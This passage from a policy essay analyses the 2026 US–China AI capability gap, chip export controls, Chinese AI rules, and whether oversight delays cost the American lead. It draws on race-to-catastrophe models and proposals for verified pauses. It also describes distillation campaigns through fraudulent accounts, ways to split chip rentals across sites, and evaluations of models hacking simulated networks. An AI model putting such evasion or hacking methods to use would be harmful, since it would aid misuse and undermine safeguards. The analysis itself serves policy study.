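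CAISI's method comes from school testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between a model's ability *θ* and a task's difficulty *δ*:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, and converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

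In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI found a much larger gap on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, some of which were private. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs into another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, the scores were 97 and 100. Public tests are easier to prepare for, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes many laboratories, not only Chinese ones, buying training data for benchmarks where they are behind.

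In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda. CAISI's chart showed the gap widening, while an index from the independent company Artificial Analysis showed it roughly constant. The suspicion is fair because CAISI is part of a government that wants to be ahead. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and its July report found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier than V4 Pro had been.

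### Why some measures show almost no gap

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported that the performance gap between US and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 percent on LiveBench, a set of public tests, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

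These percentages are a poor measure of how far behind Chinese laboratories are in time. On a test where the best models already get most questions right, even a much better model can score only a few points higher. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's model failed on 18.9 percent of the test and Anthropic's on 16.6 percent, so DeepSeek's had about 14 percent more failures.

The type of task matters more. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, in July Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, became the first Chinese model to top the coding leaderboard of Arena, a widely followed ranking site. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind at hacking. The two institutes gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models turned about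 20 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 did this with none of them. In The Last Ones, the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, though it took over the whole network in one of ten attempts.

The hacking results are more relevant to national security, though price also matters to an attacker. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with the weaker DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. More attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds by luck, but not if it lacks a skill that every attempt requires.

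The gap may now be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chip technology and a crackdown on distillation. In June, David Sacks, who had recently been the White House's AI czar, had estimated the gap at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

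A reasonable estimate is that American developers lead Chinese ones by about six months in general ability. None of the measurements covers unreleased models, so the lead inside the laboratories could be longer or shorter. The Chinese army and intelligence services may be less than six months behind in using AI, since they may adopt a good model faster than their American counterparts adopt a better one.

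### What the lead rests on

Chips are probably the most important source of the lead. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, while Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen3-Max, or one thirty-third as much. Epoch labels both estimates speculative. It is more confident in its estimate that DeepSeek used 3.4 × 10²⁴ for V3. Both Chinese models would fall well below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

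More computing doesn't guarantee a better model. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took about an eighth as much computing to train as Grok 4, yet GPT-5 has the higher score. But chips also limit how many experiments a laboratory can run before a big training run and how many customers it can serve afterwards, so a company with few chips has to choose between research and sales.

American companies can buy more chips partly because they have more money. Stanford counted $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI in 2025, more than 20 times the disclosed Chinese figure, though it cautions that Chinese state funding makes the true difference smaller. Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, had revenue of only $105 million that year. Investors still valued it at $65 billion by July 2026, so it can presumably raise money. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence expects the Chinese industry to remain unprofitable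 until perhaps 2030, because the developers of more than 1,100 language models are competing on price.

The American advantage in talent looks weaker. Between 2021 and 2024, the number of Chinese papers among the world's 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 to 41, while the number of American papers fell from 64 to 46. But citations measure only published research, and the leading American companies no longer publish many of their best methods. That secrecy is also part of the American lead, because American engineers can download and examine the Chinese model GLM-5.2, while Chinese engineers can't do the same with Claude.

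### How the lead leaks

Distillation gets around some of that secrecy. The copying laboratory puts carefully chosen questions to the better model, records its answers and any working it shows, and discards the answers it can tell are wrong before training its own model on the rest. That model can then learn how the better one plans a long job or corrects its mistakes.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Each account averaged about 667 exchanges, which a busy programmer could reach. A limit on each account would therefore miss much of the copying, so Anthropic has to look for accounts that behave alike or share payment details.

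The accusation comes from a competitor, and even if it is true, distillation explains only part of China's progress. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion, over 900 times as many. A laboratory still needs chips and engineers to build a good model before it can use copied answers to improve it.

Copying may also produce uneven models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor hacking results. This is plausible because American developers try to block requests for working attacks, so a laboratory copying their models' answers would collect few good examples. Relying on a rival's answers also makes it hard to overtake that rival.

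Stealing a model's weights would close the gap with that model at once, so protecting weights in data centres matters. Smuggled chips help more slowly, because the buyer still has to train a model on them. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips through extensive smuggling networks. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce put it and six other South-East Asian companies on a trade blacklist on 23 November.

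Smuggling was often unnecessary because Chinese companies could rent the same chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China. Data centres there bought the chips and let Chinese customers use them over the internet. The chips stayed outside China, but customers could still bring the trained models' weights back.

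### American chip policy in December 2026

The United States began restricting advanced AI chips for China in October 2022. A year later it stopped using the speed at which chips exchange data to decide which ones to restrict, and used their computing power per unit of area instead. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* adds that the new rules covered weaker chips and more countries. In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating American export law.

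The Trump administration then loosened the controls on sales, agreeing in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip but no longer the newest, to approved Chinese customers. It approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If Tencent's chips had all been H200s, which have about the same peak speed as H100s, they could in theory have completed a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about eight days.

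None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. Some of the opposition to the sales came from Beijing. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese authorities had told customs agents not to let H200s into the country. China wants its companies to buy domestic chips, even if this leaves its laboratories short of computing power for a while.

Commerce tightened the rules on renting out computing power with an interim rule on remote access, in force since 19 November. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre offering more than 12 million points of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or parents in China or certain other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions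 of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 or H200 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 750 of these chips.

A Malaysian data centre needs a licence to rent 1,000 H200s to a Chinese laboratory, because the total is 16 million, but not to rent out 500, which total 8 million. It also needs permission to switch chips it bought for local customers to a Chinese one. Existing arrangements above the limit need a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers someone else training a model on such chips and supplying it to a Chinese company.

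At full speed, 750 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only about 52 days to match the training of DeepSeek-V3. In practice both would take longer. The limit is therefore low enough to prevent a frontier training run at one site, but still allows experiments and smaller models. It applies to a single data centre or several linked ones, so a Chinese laboratory might still rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. Those chips would be hard to use together for one large training run, but quite useful for running models for customers.

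The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), chips for American companies in those countries are exempt if the companies meet reporting requirements. The article also says the rental limit does not cover systems that recommend products or videos, an exemption that may be hard to police because the same chips can train a language model.

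Commerce may have trouble defending the rule in court because it departs from the department's earlier guidance on cloud services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the new authority. Commerce now maintains that its 2023 rules already banned renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through the cloud. But its May 2025 guidance, summarised in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, treated training models for Chinese companies on rented chips as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use, which suggests that Commerce did not then consider the rentals themselves illegal.

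The two policies also conflict. Since November, renting 1,000 chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company has required a licence, yet Commerce had licensed the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips to buyers in China itself. Congress may resolve the conflict. Lawmakers from both parties want to add chip controls to the annual defence bill, and both parties' House leaders support the idea. One proposal, from the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Lawmakers have also drawn on the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the BLADE Act. None of these proposals had become law by the start of December.

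Tighter controls would lengthen the lead by an uncertain amount. Lea argues that Chinese companies are learning to get more from domestic hardware, which weakens the effect of the restrictions. Ahmed's report suggests that the restrictions still hurt these companies. Both can be true if Chinese engineers are getting more from each chip but still can't get enough chips.

### What China requires before a public launch

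The main Chinese rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which have applied to services offered to the public in mainland China since August 2023. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, Article 17 requires its provider to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots. Officials can inspect a service and require the provider to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work.

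The need for government approval can delay a product's release. Baidu unveiled its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but opened it fully to the public only at the end of August, after winning approval. Baidu could keep improving the model in the meantime.

The measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and ban anything that incites people to overthrow the state. They also ban discrimination, false information and violations of other people's rights. A provider that finds illegal content must stop producing it, retrain or adjust the model, and report the matter.

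A technical document of February 2024 set out how companies should test for this. A national standard has since replaced it. Under the document, a provider had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000 answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones. The 5 percent limit prevented a company from passing with a chatbot that refused every question about China.

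These tests do more to protect the government from embarrassment than to prevent hacking. The 31 risks mostly concerned politics, discrimination, business misconduct and personal rights, so a model with strong hacking skills could pass. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software. The model also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, does cover weapons and loss of control over AI, but it is voluntary.

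Two newer sets of rules also concern products. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. Rules on human-like services, such as chatbots that act as friends or partners, took effect on 15 July 2026. The regulators' December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. It also proposed a security assessment for any such service with a million registered users or 100,000 active ones a month. These duties could make a companion app slower and more expensive to launch, but they have little effect on how soon a laboratory can train a better model.

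### What slows research

Article 2 of the 2023 measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A laboratory can therefore train a model, test it and use it to write code without registering it. The exemption matters for competition with the United States because laboratories increasingly use their unreleased models to speed up their own research.

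A company that runs a chatbot in China has to register it, but China's measures do not clearly treat publishing a model's weights on a foreign website as a service to the mainland public. The Chinese models that most worry American officials may therefore fall outside China's strictest rules.

Some rules affect development. Under the 2024 technical document, a company planning a public service had to sample its sources of training data and reject any in which more than 5 percent of the material was illegal or harmful. Some of this work had to happen before training. China's 2023 rules on ethics in science go further, requiring an ethics committee to review certain research projects. Outside experts must also review the development of algorithms that could mobilise public opinion, unless another approval process already covers the ethical questions. This expert review is the closest China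 comes to a check on AI research, though it targets social influence rather than hacking or loss of control.

The state also influences companies by means other than AI regulation. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1 percent stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, so a Chinese security agency that wanted early access to a model would have much less need of a voluntary scheme like the NSA's. Such influence can speed up research, by directing money and computing power to favoured companies, or slow it down, as when officials blocked the H200 chips. That decision has probably delayed Chinese laboratories' research more than chatbot registration has.

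Chinese companies sometimes hold models back too. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A single company's delay is not a reliable safeguard, and a competitor could publish a similar model a month later. But if Beijing decided to make such delays compulsory, it could build on its existing registration system and its officials' power to inspect models.

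## What oversight costs in speed and when the cost is worth paying

Phillips (2026), in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*, describes the risk of China getting ahead as the main argument against regulating AI. The argument has four premises: that the American lead is short, that oversight would use up much of it, that Chinese laboratories would not slow down in response, and that losing the lead would do more harm than oversight prevents.

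David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, warned in June that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead, according to Moriarty's *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026). In August he attacked the proposed industry regulator as a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for their licences. "China's gonna win if we do this," he said, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). President Trump said in September that the country would be in "a very bad position" if it didn't win at AI.

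Technology companies and their investors have argued this way for years. Woodhouse, in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, quotes a 2023 essay in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". In 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to neutralise any benefit China might get from American companies having to follow burdensome state laws. Woodhouse accuses Sacks of inconsistency because Sacks also wanted to let Nvidia sell all but its newest chips to Chinese companies. The charge seems fair, but it doesn't refute the argument, since someone could oppose both the regulation and the chip sales.

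The first premise is roughly right. The lead is about six months in general ability and perhaps four in hacking. The calculations below use four months, which favours the critics of oversight.

### What earlier regulation did to innovation

The best evidence that regulation can reduce innovation comes from France, where labour law becomes much stricter once a company has 50 employees. The company must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen expected a company with 49 employees to have less reason to innovate, because success would push it over the threshold. They did find a sharp drop in the share of innovative companies just below 50 employees.

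Those companies might have differed from others in some unrelated way, so the economists also tested how companies responded when demand grew in their export markets, which normally leads to more innovation. Companies just below the threshold responded much less than others. According to ITIF (2021), a think tank, an earlier version of the study covered more than 150,000 companies between 1994 and 2007. From these results and an economic model, Aghion and his co-authors estimate that the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent. That would lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent.

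The rules reduced the number of minor improvements but not of radical inventions, probably because a company that is going to cross the threshold anyway wants a success big enough to justify the cost.

This study is relevant to how Congress sets thresholds. Hardly any company would give up billions in sales to stay below the FRONTIER Act's $5 billion revenue threshold, but a developer could easily plan a training run to end just short of 10²⁶ operations. The study has little bearing on OpenAI or Google, which are far above any size threshold and can't avoid a rule by staying small.

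*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a much larger effect from the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR. The study followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. When the law took effect in May 2018, about a third of the available apps disappeared, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2 percent. The economists estimate that the smaller choice of apps would eventually reduce consumers' benefit from the app market by 32 percent. In their survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app.

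Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control group and left out an important variable, so it probably overstated how many apps the GDPR had driven out. A control group would have been hard to find because few apps fell outside the law, which applies to any company that handles Europeans' personal data, wherever the company is based.

Even if the estimate is right, app developers are very different from frontier laboratories. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would ruin a developer with $5 million in revenue, but it would be 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion. The GDPR study is therefore better evidence for the complaint that regulation protects big companies from small rivals. Sacks calls this "regulatory capture". Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, similarly argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet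 With A Press Office* (2026) that rules only rich laboratories can afford to follow would let those laboratories write the rules and shut others out. Congress can avoid much of this problem by exempting small developers from the expensive duties, as the FRONTIER Act does.

The EU's AI Act would be a closer comparison than either study, but the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so it is too early to measure the Act's effect. For now, the main burden of oversight on the largest developers has to be estimated from the time it would take.

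### A 30-day review of four models a year

Suppose American developers are 120 days ahead and finish a new model every 91 days, or four a year, and a law requires a 30-day review of each one. The time lost depends on whether developers can work on the next model during the review.

| Model | Release without review | Release if research continues during review | Release if research stops during review |
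|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 91 | Day 121 | Day 121 |
| Second | Day 182 | Day 212 | Day 242 |
| Third | Day 273 | Day 303 | Day 363 |
| Fourth | Day 364 | Day 394 | Day 484 |

If research continues during each 30-day delay, every model comes out 30 days late, and the lead in released models falls from 120 days to 90 and stays there. If research stops during each delay, the delays accumulate, and the fourth model comes out 120 days late. A Chinese laboratory that started 120 days behind and kept its pace would then release an equally good model on the same day.

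A review may stop only part of a developer's research. If a developer has *n* models reviewed a year for *d* days each, and a share *h* of its research stops during each review, it loses *n* × *d* × *h* days of research a year. For example, if four models are reviewed for 30 days each, and a quarter of the research stops because engineers are busy answering the testers' questions, the developer loses 4 × 30 × 0.25 = 30 days a year.

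The voluntary scheme that Trump signed in June does not restrict research, and neither do the bills that would make the NSA's review compulsory. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could stop research, but only after a finding of catastrophic risk. Sacks objects that the Food and Drug Administration takes years to approve a product. His comparison would fit a licensing law with no deadline, but the American AI Security Act would limit a review to 60 days.

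A rule on releases can also affect research by accident. The June export order barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using two of its models. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that leaders of frontier laboratories have resented that they might lose time in the race. A Commerce Department spokesman replied that the government had addressed its concerns about Anthropic in "just two weeks".

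Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a rule that would deliberately slow research by making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next generation. Suppose the new model lets researchers work 20 percent faster. The work they do during a 60-day wait would have taken 50 days with the new model, so they would lose 10 days per model, or 40 days a year if there are four such models a year. With a 90-day wait, they would lose 60 days a year.

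The waiting period slows research more as AI does more of the work. If each new model doubled the researchers' speed, a 60-day wait would set the laboratory back 30 days per model and 120 days a year, which is the whole lead in this example. But the wait would also be more useful, because a laboratory needs more time to examine models that speed up research that much.

### The delays that developers chose

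Anthropic has already accepted a delay longer than 30 days. It postponed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to bring its behaviour closer to what its developers intend. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January. It has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It is also trying out a 14-day version of Amodei's waiting period.

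This delay affects research as well as sales, although smaller research projects continue. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. He estimates that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese laboratories. OpenAI's training pause in August was shorter, at two weeks.

Some competitors did not slow down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* says that Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing frontier models and said they were aiming for a measured pace rather than a stop. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, then paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

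Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for about a week, rose 5 percent on the day Amodei announced it. This is weak evidence, because it is only one day's share price and he also announced that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own.

These pauses make it harder to believe that a 30-day review would ruin a leading developer. Compulsory delays might do more harm, though, because a company can choose to pause when it would lose little time, while a law would apply even just before a big launch. But a law would bind Google at the same time.

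### How much Chinese laboratories depend on American ones

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese laboratories advance faster by following American ones, whereas the calculations so far have assumed that American progress doesn't affect their speed. Chinese laboratories can copy a better model's answers, buy training material cheaply months after American laboratories paid full price, and adopt methods that others have already shown to work.

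ChinaTalk relies partly on an estimate by IFP, a policy research organisation. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap researchers observe, but evidence on distillation is scarce, so the estimate could be well off.

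The figures also suggest that halving the American laboratories' computing would shorten their lead by about three months. Sixteen times the computing is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months and each doubling is worth the same amount of time, one doubling is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. Losing half their computing would reduce the laboratories' progress by much less than half, because each further improvement takes a multiple of the computing that the last one did, but it would still remove most of a four-month lead. Few of the bills before Congress would limit research nearly that much.

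Delaying releases does even less harm. Chinese laboratories can't query a model until it is released, so a delay means they get their next batch of answers later. ChinaTalk concludes that such delays would probably preserve the real gap and might widen it. This seems right for models inside the laboratories, where American research would continue. But the gap between models on sale could shrink by up to 30 days, because Chinese laboratories also make their own progress and ideas spread through researchers and papers. That would matter to an American hospital waiting for a better tool to find flaws in its systems.

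Security rules could lengthen the American lead. If distillation saves Chinese laboratories 6.5 months, halving that gain through better security would extend the lead by about three months, which is more than a 30-day review takes away.

Developers have made some progress against copying of their models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be collecting answers in bulk. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have reduced the amount of data that copiers obtain by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to less than 1 percent.

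Neither figure comes from an independent source, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Coding is especially hard to protect because when Claude writes a program on a customer's computer, the customer can see each file it edits and each test it runs. A rival can train on those steps without seeing any hidden reasoning. Alibaba's campaign, which ChinaTalk puts at 151 million exchanges with Claude, focused on software engineering and other long tasks.

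There is a good case for requiring this kind of security by law. A developer that turns away suspicious customers loses all of their payments but gets only part of the benefit, because a longer lead helps the whole American industry.

### Why competing developers take too little care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how a race can make a disaster more likely, whereas the argument from competition is about winning the race.

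In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so more safety makes a team slower. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it scores 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't mind which team succeeds when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

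Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε* ÷ *μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *ε* × *s* × *e* ÷ *μ*. The team also has a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, in which case the cut makes a disaster more likely, at an expected cost of *ε* ÷ *n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

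*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If enmity between the two teams falls to 0.5, both choose full safety and the danger disappears.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader needs only enough speed to stop the second team from trying to overtake, so its safety level is its lead divided by *e*. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster with two teams is 67 percent, compared with 50 percent when neither team knows anything about capabilities.

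Two of these results bear on American policy. A longer lead lets the leader be more careful, which is another reason to prevent theft and copying. And a disaster becomes more likely when competitors believe a rival's victory would be just as bad (*e* = 1), which is close to Andreessen's view of China.

The percentages come from a simplified model, so they shouldn't be taken as forecasts. In it, each team chooses its safety level once, only the first AI matters, and every precaution slows a team down. Nobody can copy the leader, and no government can intervene. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that rivals in such a one-time contest have no chance to watch each other and coordinate over time. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) relaxes one assumption by letting both competitors learn as they go, so the one behind may catch up or overtake.

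*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. The paper assumes that safety research advances steadily and that a disaster becomes possible when the best AI model gets ahead of it. Both companies race if the danger is low and hold back if it is high, even without any government telling them to, because a disaster would end their profits too. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

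The danger may have to be very high before two competing companies gain from slowing down. Suppose their profits grow by 30 percent a year when both race and by 15 percent when both keep to the pace of safety research. If they start level with each other and with safety research, they gain from both slowing down only if racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 15 percent a year. The public, which would bear most of the damage, would want them to slow down at a much lower risk.

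The two models also differ on the effect of knowing a rival's capabilities. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, this knowledge increases the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a company can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide here, because real companies watch and respond to each other. It supports requiring developers to report the abilities of AI systems they use only in-house.

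### Calls to slow down together

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would need. The Associated Press reports that in early December a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier development.

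According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), Sacks replied that the companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down. Anthropic's delay shows that they don't, but one company's restraint may achieve little if its competitors carry on.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories during the period between an AI that can automate programming for AI research and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, this period lasts 18 months in his model, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much of its computing each spends on research, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. If only one laboratory follows the rule, the others slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less.

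The 18 months and the 75 percent come from another group's scenario, and Gan calls his numbers illustrative. The finding that a common rule does far more than one company's promise is more useful than the exact figures. It also suggests that the September accord on safety auditors will not slow anyone down, because the accord sets no limit on speed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked Congress in November for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities, in addition to the waiting period. Under his proposal, officials could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He rejected a complete halt as neither practical nor desirable.

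American law could slow the race between Anthropic and its nearest competitors, OpenAI and Google, without China's agreement. The United States could slow down by a few weeks or a couple of months on its own, but its lead over China is too short for a slowdown of several years without China's cooperation. Gan's rule adds 51 months, several times any estimate of that lead, so the United States would fall behind if it followed the rule alone.

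### Checking that China slows down too

China might agree to a joint slowdown. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing increases risks to the country that races and makes its opponent more likely to race too. It therefore rejects the usual description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. If Beijing also fears losing control of an AI system, it may prefer a joint slowdown even to a race it has a fair chance of winning.

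Each government would still want proof that the other was complying. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a hypothetical pause in which both countries declare their computing, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and frontier training takes place only at audited sites. Such an agreement holds only while each side would have time to respond to a secret advance by the other. A pause is therefore easier to maintain if each side can detect such advances sooner or restart its own research faster.

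Detection of hidden data centres is uncertain. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats a site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100 chips as large enough to find, but says that this figure is based on one analysis and that researchers have hardly studied deliberate concealment. At full speed, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 116 days. Even at a realistic speed, a country that hid a site slightly too small to detect might complete a frontier-sized training run within a year.

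A ban on certain kinds of research would be even harder to check than a limit on chips, because researchers can discuss a better training method without building anything. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes a technical body with staff from several signatory countries, so that no government would have to trust another to police itself.

Talks between Washington and Beijing could start with something smaller than a pause. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the two governments exchange the locations of major AI data centres and information about what their unreleased models can do. This would give each some warning of dangerous progress and practice in checking the other's claims. The locations could also help an attacker in a war, but large data centres are hard to hide from satellites anyway. Information about unreleased models is more sensitive, and American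 companies would reasonably worry that it might help their Chinese competitors.

### What a month of the lead is worth

Someone who accepts the first three premises can still think oversight worthwhile if coming second would be much less harmful than a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) contains a formula that helps to make the comparison. It puts the leader's chance of winning at

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*Δ* ÷ *σ*))

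where *Δ* is the size of the lead, *σ* measures how unpredictable progress is, and e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Suppose we measure both in months and set *σ* at 3. A four-month lead gives the United States a 79 percent chance of finishing first. A three-month lead gives 73 percent, and no lead gives 50 percent. A review that delays releases by 30 days therefore costs at most 6 percentage points, while one that uses up the whole lead costs 29.

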